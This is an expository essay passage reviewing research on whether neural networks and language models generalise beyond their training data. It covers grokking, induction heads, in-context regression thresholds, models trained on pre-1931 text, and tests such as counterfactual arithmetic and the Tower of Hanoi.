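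2. It combined the two points using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$, which gives the point for the sum.

3. It gave each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

With one value of $w$, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998 and the right answer gets 1. The network used five values. The wrong answers that score close to 1 are different for each value, so adding up the scores made the right answer stand out. Performance got worse when Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the output that belonged to these five values, and improved slightly when they removed the rest.

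The rotation method had also been developing gradually for several thousand passes through the data before the test score jumped, while the network still relied on memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large parameters, and the rotation method needed smaller ones than memorisation did, so the network lost the memorised answers and the score jumped.

This result counts against the idea that the same design and objective must produce the same kind of computation. Only the network's parameters changed, yet it went from a lookup table to an exact method. It also used smooth rotations to do discrete arithmetic, a task Chollet considers such networks poorly suited to. But this is modest evidence of generality, because all 113 numbers appeared in training. The test sums were new combinations of known parts, which is the third rung of the ladder in the second section. The network could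 not even represent a number from a larger clock.

The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes work by Saxe and Sodhani in which networks tend to settle on the solution they can learn fastest. This is a reason to expect training to find shared rules fairly often, because a rule that applies to many examples gets frequent, consistent updates, whereas a memorised answer gets an update only when its own example comes up. But the clock network memorised first, so this is only a tendency, and it depends on the data and the training procedure.

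Induction heads are a second example, and they occur in real language models. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An attention head is one of several units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vorlet Quimby, and the word "Vorlet" comes up again a page later. A head in an early layer has marked each position with the word before it, so "Quimby" is marked with "Vorlet". A head in a later layer then attends to the position marked "Vorlet" and raises the probability of "Quimby" as the next word. This doesn't require a stored fact about Vorlet Quimby, and the model has none because the name is invented.

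Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this measure improved sharply during a short stretch of training, as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such improvement. They can't normally form induction heads, which work in two steps, because the second step needs the result of the first. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models showed the improvement too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

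In this case, adding a second layer of the same kind, the most ordinary way to make a network bigger, gave it an ability that no amount of training had given it with one layer. Chollet could rightly object that the copying procedure is a program stored in training, which the model merely applies to new words, and copying is a long way from mastering an unfamiliar task. But a stored procedure that works on arbitrary new content is much more than a database record, and the interesting question is how general such procedures can get.

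### A rule and its exceptions in one network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026, Physical Review X) analyses a case simple enough to solve mathematically in which a network both memorises facts and learns the underlying rule. This counts against critics who, as often happens, treat proof that a model has memorised something as evidence that it hasn't learned the rule.

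Each example is a list $x$ of $d$ random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a hidden rule, the sign of $w_\star \cdot x$ for some unknown list $w_\star$. A coin toss sets the label for the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples. These are the facts, which, like irregular verbs, can't be worked out from a rule. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. Farné and colleagues test the learner on new examples that follow the rule and on the facts it saw in training.

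A linear classifier, which has only $d$ parameters, can't do both tasks well. Any setting that makes it good at one makes it bad at the other. A network with a wide layer of fixed random units can do both if it has enough units. In the limit of infinite width, it becomes a kernel machine of the sort described in the second section, and its notion of similarity behaves like

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2.$$

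Here $\rho$ measures how closely two inputs point in the same direction, with 1 for identical inputs and values near 0 for unrelated ones. If $d$ is 10,000, two random inputs typically have a $\rho$ of about 0.01, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The first term still connects different examples and lets the learner pick up the rule. The second almost vanishes unless the learner sees the same example again, so the learner can use it to store a fact with little effect on its other answers.

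When the learner minimises squared error, the best balance between the terms is

$$\frac{\mu_1^2}{\mu_\star^2} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1}.$$

If a tenth of the examples are facts, the two terms should be about equally strong (a ratio of 1.06). If half are facts, the ratio falls to 0.19, because the learner needs more storage. With a tenth of the examples as facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, the balanced learner recalls every fact and gets 20.8% of new examples wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method for the rule alone.

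The model also has a proved limit that more data can't remove. With squared error and fixed random units, the error on new examples shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^{-1/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per dimension, compared with $\alpha^{-1}$ for the best possible method. Halving the error therefore takes four times the data instead of twice. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could reach the faster rate and still remember the facts.

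They did find that learned features help with real photographs. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and mixed in 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels. With random features, the best setting for cats and dogs lost a substantial share of the car labels. In a four-layer network with learned features, the best setting for cats and dogs kept all of them. A two-layer network with the same number of parameters fell in between, though the researchers don't conclude that depth alone made the difference. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* extends the theory to Transformers, where a small model can hold the rule in one part of its internal representation and use an independent part for the facts.

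When a language model recites a passage word for word, we learn little about whether it also has general rules. But the result is little help with unfamiliar tasks, because the new examples it covers follow the same rule and come from the same distribution as the training examples.

### What changed between 2020 and 2026

Developers have kept the Transformer's basic form but changed much of what surrounds it, including the training objective, so the premise that only size has changed is also out of date.

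| Change | What it alters | Parameters fixed during use? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Each layer has many feed-forward networks and uses only a few for each token | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | The training objective, from predicting text to earning rewards | Yes |
| Long reasoning | The number of steps the model takes in sequence | Yes |
| External memory and tools | What the model can store, look up or run outside itself | Yes |
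| Test-time training | The parameters, which gradient descent adjusts on the task's own examples | No |

Mixture-of-experts layers are the only change in the table to the layers themselves. They are also the easiest change to count as scale, because they let developers add parameters without a matching rise in computation. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Samy Jelassi and colleagues found in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning, which is roughly what the ceiling claim predicts.

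External tools make a bigger difference. A coding agent given the cup problem can write and run a short program to track the cups, which gives an exact answer for a list of any length. Chollet objected that networks can't assemble a new program on the spot. A frozen model with a code interpreter does this in a fairly literal sense, although it's an open question whether it can write the right program for a truly unfamiliar problem.

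Chollet credits o3's success on ARC-AGI to adaptation during the test. He counts both test-time training and search through chains of thought as such adaptation, and therefore as a break with scaling. He points out that every leading entry in the 2024 ARC Prize competition used some form of test-time adaptation. A defender of scaling can answer that developers scaled up RL and reasoning just as they had scaled up pretraining, and that o3 used a great deal of computation to score 76%, at a cost of about $200 a puzzle.

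That part of the dispute is about what "scaling" means. Whichever meaning is used, o3's score is evidence against blaming the architecture, because o3 is still a language model of the same general family. The score is compatible only with the narrower claim that base models have a ceiling when they answer directly.

Researchers have also proposed changes to the design itself. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* uses a language model to read each event and a separate exact component to do the tracking. Looped Transformers, the subject of *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), run the same layers repeatedly before they answer, so they can take more sequential steps without more parameters or written text. Such designs would be good to compare with ordinary Transformers in the first section's test of the ceiling claim, provided that the ordinary Transformers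 can write out their reasoning.

### Learning after deployment

Four of the five changes in the table leave the parameters fixed during use, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still describe fixed parameters as normal practice in August 2026. A model can learn a lot within one long conversation, but none of it reaches the parameters, so the next conversation starts from the same network. A year in a new job changes how a person works, and it is hard to call a system fully general if it can't change in a similar way. This is now the strongest argument for the ceiling claim, and it is close to Sutton's objection to language models.

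Developers can't just leave training switched on, because networks that learn one thing after another tend to lose the earlier things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The degree-five polynomial shows how this happens. Suppose we fit it to the sine from −π to π, then train it only on measurements from π to 3π, the next full wave. Its six parameters settle on the same curve shifted right by $2\pi$. Since nothing in the new measurements keeps the old answers in place, the polynomial now gives about −23 at $x = 0$, where it used to be almost exactly right.

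Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces forgetting, but this takes a lot of compute when the old examples are most of the web. It also doesn't remove the stability gap, in which performance on old tasks drops when training on a new one begins and recovers only later. Research on the problem continues, and according to Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), researchers at Groningen and Leuven hope to use a particular kind of forgetting in artificial networks to understand how human brains learn.

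In principle, a model with fixed parameters could still learn. Kolaitis and Sengupta list proofs that a Transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any computer program. That includes a learning algorithm that keeps its own adjustable parameters in the written text. In practice, this would be extremely slow and would overflow the context window. They give an example window size of 256,000 tokens, about the length of two novels.

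Developers instead let models keep notes. An agent can save what it has learned to files and read them at the start of its next task. This works well for facts and explicit instructions, but may work less well for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a suspicious shadow. Test-time training, unlike note-taking, changes the parameters, but adjusting a model for one puzzle is much easier than letting it accumulate skills for months without damaging the old ones.

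Researchers could test how much frozen parameters matter by putting two copies of a model to work for several months in a field new to both. One copy would only keep notes, and the other would also update its parameters. The test would be repeated with models of different sizes. If the note-keeping copy levelled off at about the same point at every size while the other kept improving, that would be real support for the claim that frozen parameters impose a ceiling. If larger note-keeping models kept closing the gap, frozen parameters would be more of an inconvenience than a ceiling.

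## What can a model do when researchers control everything it has learned from?

Because the training data of leading models is secret, a defender of the coverage claim can explain away almost any success by suggesting that the data included a closely similar task. That explanation doesn't work for models that researchers train from scratch with something deliberately left out of the data, although most of these models are tiny by comparison.

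### New functions and new families of functions

For *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Steve Yadlowsky, Lyric Doshi and Nilesh Tripuraneni trained Transformers of about 9.5 million parameters only on numerical functions. Each prompt gave example inputs and outputs of a function, and the model had to predict the output for another input. The functions came from a few families, such as linear functions and sine waves. On new functions from these families, the model identified the family from the prompt and predicted about as well as a model trained on that family alone. It did badly on functions outside the families. A model trained on linear functions and sine waves failed on an even mixture of the two and on sine waves of much higher or lower frequency than those in training.

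In the same year, Allan Raventós and colleagues measured how many different tasks a model has to see before it learns a general method, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. A hidden list $w$ of eight numbers defined each task. The prompt paired example inputs $x_i$ with noisy outputs $y_i = w \cdot x_i + \text{noise}$, and a small Transformer had to predict the next output. The researchers trained each network on a fixed collection of $M$ hidden lists, then tested it on lists it had never seen.

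A network could memorise the $M$ lists and average them, giving more weight to those that match the examples:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/2\sigma^2}},$$

where $E_j$ is the total squared error of list $w_j$ on the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is a form of lookup. Alternatively, the network could calculate $w$ from the examples with a standard method called ridge regression,

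$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and outputs. Ridge regression works for any list, whether or not the network has met it.

With up to about 16,000 training tasks, the networks behaved like the lookup formula and did poorly on new lists. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they began to behave like ridge regression, and with more tasks they solved new ones almost as well as possible. Similarity to the training lists can't explain this success, because by a rough calculation the closest of 32,768 random lists still differs from a new one by about a third of the new list's length.

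The lookup formula also gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, because it uses the fact that only $M$ lists occur in training. A network that fitted its training distribution perfectly would have used this formula. These networks became more general by fitting slightly less well than they could have, which counts against the idea that a network's abilities consist in how closely it approximates its training distribution.

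The two studies don't conflict. Every new task in the second was still linear, so the networks had learned one family of tasks, while Yadlowsky and colleagues tested what happens outside the family a model has learned. But the variety threshold does contradict the narrow version of the coverage claim, that a model can do a task only if it has seen that task or a close relative in training.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues studied coverage in much larger models. They took 34 existing models that link pictures with text and counted how often each of about 4,000 concepts appeared in the five collections they were trained on, which are open to inspection. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. If each tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points, for instance, going from 20% to 60% takes 10,000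 times as many. People had described these models as recognising things "zero-shot", meaning without training on them, but the study suggests that most of that success came from exposure during training. It is weaker evidence about concepts that training lacked entirely, because it relates performance to how often concepts appeared.

### New combinations of known parts

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, applied the same approach to written reasoning. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters to transform strings of letters using two operations. Rotation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shift moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the intermediate string before its answer.

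The models got every problem right when the pair of operations had appeared in training. Models trained on rotation twice, rotation then shift, and shift then rotation got the whole solution right on 0.01% of problems that used shift twice, a pair they had not seen. Models scored zero on problems with an operation missing from their training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that distance from that distribution matters more than the model's size or architecture.

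The models' mistakes show that their answers did not depend on their written steps in the way they should have. On shift-twice problems, the models wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. When models trained only on rotation then shift were asked for shift then rotation, they wrote the wrong steps and got the right answer every time, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. In the five-item rearrangement experiments in the last section, by contrast, models relied on their written steps and failed without them.

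I would not put much weight on the zero, though.

Nothing in training or in the prompt defined the missing operation, so a person would have scored zero too. The 0.01% result is a real failure, but these models had seen only three pairs of operations, one of which (rotating twice by 13) restores the original string. Raventós and colleagues' networks needed over 16,000 tasks before they stopped relying on lookup. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned an unseen pair once it made up about 0.015% of further training data. Learning a new task from so little experience is evidence of generality as the first section defines it.

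Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They prove that, with high probability,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ is the number of training examples, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With no overlap, the right-hand side is at least $2B$, which is more than the loss can ever be. The theorem therefore allows failure on new tasks without predicting it.

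Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025). They trained standard networks on tasks built from a set of modules and withheld some of the combinations. When they increased both the data and the network size, the networks began to solve the withheld combinations, as long as training covered the space of tasks well enough. The researchers also proved that the number of neurons needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Twenty modules that can each be on or off produce about a million tasks, so a network that learns the modules needs far less capacity than one that learns each task separately.

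*COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, checks this finding. Its researchers trained models of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters on 100,000 examples and found that larger models were not noticeably better on new combinations. But they kept the amount of data fixed. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) suggests that this limitation matters, because image models trained from scratch generalized when their data included a wider variety of combinations, but not when they were only given more data.

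Varied training examples can help a network handle combinations it has not seen. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, and a network represents a red cube as the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "cube". There are 10,000 combinations but only 200 parts, so a well-chosen set of about 200 combinations can determine the rest. The network could fit a million more pictures of red cubes and blue spheres without separating colour from shape.

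### Programs with unfamiliar structures

The most detailed of these experiments is the 2026 study by Voigt and colleagues. Their models received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a formula that reproduced all of them. The formulas combined $x$ with the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root, using at most six operations, which gave about 7 million distinct formulas. Each model trained on a million of them, and the test set had 1,000. The models had two to eight layers, and the largest had roughly 14 million parameters by the usual rule of thumb.

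The researchers first changed how often each kind of program appeared in the training data. They sampled one training set evenly across the shapes of the programs' output curves ("semantic"), another across the structures of the formulas ("syntactic"), and a third across functionally distinct programs ("diverse"). The table gives the share of test programs that the models solved on the first attempt.

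| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

The model trained on the diverse set succeeded about 19% of the time on every test, while the semantic model's success rate fell by two-thirds on tests unlike its training data. The label "diverse" is slightly misleading, because this set clustered around the most common programs and the other two sets included more unusual ones. It was, however, reasonably spread out in both respects.

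Voigt and colleagues then left whole regions of program behaviour out of training. When they withheld the fifth of programs whose output curves were furthest from typical, the models solved the same share, 13.1%, of programs inside and outside the training region. Both rates rose together as the researchers added computation. The models clearly succeeded on behaviour that was missing from training, as long as they could write the formula in a familiar form.

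Voigt and colleagues withheld from training the fifth of programs with the least typical structures. The success rate was 18.8% on structures like those in training and 13.0% on the withheld ones, a relative drop of about 30%. More computation raised both rates but also widened the gap between them.

The table suggests that unusual structures aren't simply harder, because the diverse model, whose training included some of them, did just as well on the syntactic test, which is rich in them. With ten attempts per problem instead of one, the gap grew from 5.8 to 11.1 percentage points but shrank slightly as a share of the success rate inside the region, from 30% to 27%. A gap in percentage points tends to widen whenever both rates rise, so the wider gap doesn't show that larger models were relatively worse at new structures.

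Voigt and colleagues also point out that each equal gain in success required multiplying computation by the same factor, and they call this an architectural bottleneck. That label seems too strong, because the same pattern held inside the training region and they didn't compare architectures.

Their error analysis gives the critics better support. Among programs outside the training distribution, the ones the models solved were closer to a training program than the ones they failed on. Most failures were near misses. Only 20 to 26 of 1,000 answers broke the rules of the formula language, and many wrong formulas followed the target curve closely without matching it. The degree-five polynomial from the first section likewise fits the curve well without having the rule.

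In a second version, Voigt and colleagues kept only one program for each function, so a model no longer saw the same function in different forms during training. The best score fell to 2.4%, and the penalty for new structures rose to 56%. They take this as evidence that the models had relied on seeing the alternative forms. But the training set was also a tenth of its former size, which could account for much of the fall. The 56% penalty is also a drop between two very low success rates, from roughly four programs in a thousand to two.

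None of these models could write out reasoning, test a formula against the data, or revise one that was nearly right, all of which a coding agent does. The study is therefore about what a small network can produce directly.

### Facts that appear only once

Variety can also affect how often a model proposes something new and true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) start from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result. If 300 of 1,000 observed statements occurred exactly once, the next statement has about a 30% chance of being one nobody has recorded. They define the monofact rate, $\hat\mu$, as the share of statements seen exactly once.

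A model whose probabilities match the world should give about that much probability to statements it has never seen. Some will be true and many will be false. If no plausible candidate has more than a probability $\beta$ of being true, the model's expected rate of discoveries is at most

$$\beta\,(\hat\mu + \text{calibration error} + \text{sampling error}).$$

With $\hat\mu = 0.3$, $\beta = 0.2$ and negligible errors, at most 6% of what the model produces would be discoveries, and for each one it would also produce at least four plausible falsehoods. On this account, the property of the data that makes a model produce falsehoods also lets it make discoveries.

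To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained open-weight models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted a model's answer as a discovery if it matched one in a test set compiled after the model's original training data ended. In two families of models, those trained on more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries, and the diversity of the training sets did not explain the difference. The benefit carried over from one science to the other only when training also included some data from the target science. The researchers controlled only part of what the models had learned from, because they did not choose the pretraining data.

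### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers withhold whole fields of knowledge from a language model of reasonable size by training it only on text from before those fields existed.

Giving a modern model disguised versions of known discoveries is a poor substitute for controlling what it has learned from. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's did and Lorentz's aether theory did not. The model was right in 87% of trials when the names were visible and in 48%, about chance, when the researchers replaced them. Relativity was the only episode on which it still did well, because it could recognise the algebra. The test had just five episodes, and removing the names also removes physical meaning that a person would use. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig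 and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably either.

Talkie-1930 is the largest of the historical models described here. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) built TypewriterLM, whose training data stops at 1913. The training data for GPT-1900 stops at 1900. Luo and colleagues compared all three models.

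| Model | Parameters | Tokens of old text | Earlier events recalled | School science test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |

The fourth column gives the share of historical events before each model's cutoff that its best conversational version could explain and date correctly. The last column gives each base model's score on the harder part of a multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scores 51.6% on that part.

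Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computation as Talkie, but on text from the web. Comparing the two shows the effect of the data alone. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on questions drawn from texts of 1831 to 1930. Talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, against 18.2% for its twin and 10.8% for a modern model with 72 billion parameters. On these questions, training on the right text helped more than having over five times as many parameters, although the questions partly reward familiarity with period style.

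The most direct test of the coverage claim uses programming, which no text from 1930 could teach. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of old-text and web-text models at a range of sizes. They showed each model a few short Python programs, then gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. The old-text models did far worse than their web-text counterparts, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. In one case, a model was given a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward, and it correctly wrote the decoding function.

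This is close to the deletion test in the first section, and the larger models kept some advantage, which the narrow coverage claim doesn't predict. But the effect is small. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a slight change to an example in the prompt, such as the decoder, which differs from the encoder only in a minus sign. Allowing a hundred attempts also makes lucky successes much more likely, since a model with a 0.1% chance per attempt would solve a problem about 10% of the time. Levine and colleagues say the ability must still improve a lot before it is notable.

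Attempts to get such models to produce later scientific ideas have yielded only fragments. The developer of GPT-1900 used reinforcement learning to train it on experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one intermediate version on the project's physics evaluation. It's hard to count this as discovery, because whoever chose the experiments already knew which ones would overturn the old theory. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 110 million parameters, trained on about 30 million tokens in which the only astronomy was Earth-centred. The model occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it never reasoned its way to a Sun-centred system. The researchers suspect it was too small to keep an explanation consistent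 over several sentences.

### Could a model with 1911 knowledge find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

The test is attractive because many of the ingredients of general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody yet had the idea that matter curves space and time, or the equations for it. The result would also be easy to check. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun bends starlight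 by half the amount that the finished theory gives, so a model that merely repeated the physics of its time would get the wrong number.

A success would mean little if the model had read the answer, and it is hard to keep later text out of the training data. An early version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which Luo and colleagues traced to a journal whose later volumes carried the date of its first issue. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 model was trained on some text from after 1900, so its developer made a stricter version. Using modern models in fine-tuning can also introduce later ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge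 Talkie's answers, whereas Luo and colleagues allowed almost no words in TypewriterLM's training answers that weren't in the historical source.

The measured leaks may understate how much later text got into the training data. TypewriterLM's leakiest version could explain and date about 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but it could do so for only 6.2% of events before the cutoff, which it had a fair chance to learn. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training data included text about roughly 1.5% of later events. A single popular article on relativity might be enough to spoil the 1911 test.

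The test can't be run properly on existing models. Talkie's training text runs to 1930, long after general relativity became famous. TypewriterLM's cutoff is only two years later than the test requires, but its text is in English, and Einstein published mainly in German. Its collection of scientific papers makes up 0.13% of the text.

A model's failure to produce original physics is informative only if the model is otherwise good enough at physics to have had a chance. We would therefore learn very little from failure by a model of Talkie's size, even with perfect data. Talkie's training took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations (roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens), and Chinchilla, from 2022, used about 29 times as many. Much of Talkie's text also comes from faulty scans. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw scanned text learned only 30%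 as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie has had none of the large-scale reinforcement learning on long reasoning that separates o3 from GPT-4o. We would not expect original physics even from a web-trained model of the same size and computation, which has read about general relativity many times.

Some people expect even a very capable language model to fail. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes an argument by Zahavy, who also uses general relativity as the example. He argues that such a discovery requires abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that language models can't do this because they handle the language of physics without any bodily experience of the physical world. He proposes grounding them in models that simulate the world and respond to actions. His version of the ceiling claim is more useful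 than most because he specifies the limit in advance. Testing it would require a historical model that can already do the physics of 1911 well.

The main obstacle may be getting enough text to train that model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. A more capable model would probably require methods that depend less on human writing, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics that people already knew in 1911.

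### What separates the successes from the failures

Most of these results make sense if combining known things is a skill that models learn from varied training. Yadlowsky and colleagues' models were trained on linear functions and sine waves but never on mixtures of two families, and they couldn't mix them. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on three pairs of operations and couldn't form the fourth. Redhardt and colleagues' networks trained on many combinations and then solved new ones. Voigt and colleagues' models, trained on a million varied programs, kept about 70% of their success on unfamiliar structures. This is an interpretation, since the studies differ in many other ways. But the variety threshold found by Raventós and colleagues supports it directly, because they changed only the number of tasks.

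If this is right, the narrow coverage claim is false for new members of a family and for new combinations when a model has had enough varied practice. It remains plausible for whole new families, at least in small models. Developers face the same issue when they choose how wide a range of environments to use in reinforcement learning.

Small models are better evidence of what training can produce than of what it can't. A small Transformer's switch from lookup to ridge regression shows that gradient descent can find a general method, and a larger network can represent the same method. When a small model fails, it may be because the model is too small, its data is too narrow or it had no chance to reason. The threshold of 16,000 to 33,000 tasks applies only to one kind of network and lists of eight numbers, and nobody knows the equivalent for tasks written in English.

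The deletion test would be more decisive with a modern training set and models ranging from a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, but that would be extremely expensive. Levine and colleagues have come closest so far with their pairs of models, and they plan a successor at the level of GPT-3, which took about 15 times as much computation as Talkie. If a model of that size, still trained only on old text, could learn from a few examples to write programs longer than a line or two, the coverage claim would be much harder to defend.

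## How do models handle altered problems and tasks made to be new?

Researchers can't retrain a leading model every time they want to leave something out of its data, so to test it on something new, they have to change a familiar problem or invent an unfamiliar one. Models looked brittle on changed problems between 2023 and 2025. They also looked brittle on invented problems until scores on the best-known test of this kind rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November 2026.

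### Familiar problems with something changed

If a model has learned a method, a change that leaves the method valid shouldn't hurt it much. In base nine, for example, you carry at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84. Someone who knows how to add has to adjust only that step, while someone who has only memorised sums in base ten can't use them here.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues applied this idea to eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but got well under half of the sums right in base nine. To check whether it could interpret base nine at all, the researchers also asked it which number comes next in that base, and it usually answered correctly. Its scores fell on the other tasks too, though it kept some ability. The researchers concluded that such models have some general skill but rely heavily on procedures tied to the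 usual version of a task. People also find base nine harder, which could explain part of the drop, but a person with a pencil and plenty of time wouldn't get most two-digit sums wrong.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a smaller change in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The score of Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, fell from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o's fell by less than one percentage point. They then added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Scores dropped by about 66 percentage points for the worst-affected model, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

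The extra remark tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant numbers, not whether it has memorised the problem. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model trained on them can learn to use every number it is given. Many pupils learn the same habit, but it is still a failure of generality because it only works on the kind of problem it was learned from.

### The Illusion of Thinking

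In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), another Apple team, led by Parshin Shojaee, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small stacks, but their accuracy had collapsed by ten discs, which take at least 1,023 moves. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

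Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the models had run into limits on output length because the test required them to list every move. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases.

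The objection about the river puzzle is correct, but the one about output length explains less. At roughly ten tokens a move, solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes about 10,000 tokens. Claude's limit was 64,000, so the list of moves would not have exceeded it until about thirteen discs. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, reran both puzzles. When given only solvable river crossings, models solved cases with over 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they could work through the moves a few at a time.

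A model can collapse in this way even if it knows the method. Suppose it makes each move correctly 99.93% of the time and can't undo a mistake. It would finish eight discs in 84% of attempts, ten discs in about half, and twelve discs in 6%. This is the ten-step calculation from the fourth section with more steps. Catching mistakes can prevent such a collapse. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, took votes among copies to catch mistakes, and completed the 1,048,575 moves for twenty discs without an error. But the researchers had divided the task into steps, so the result shows that the models could carry out the method reliably, not that they could organise the work themselves.

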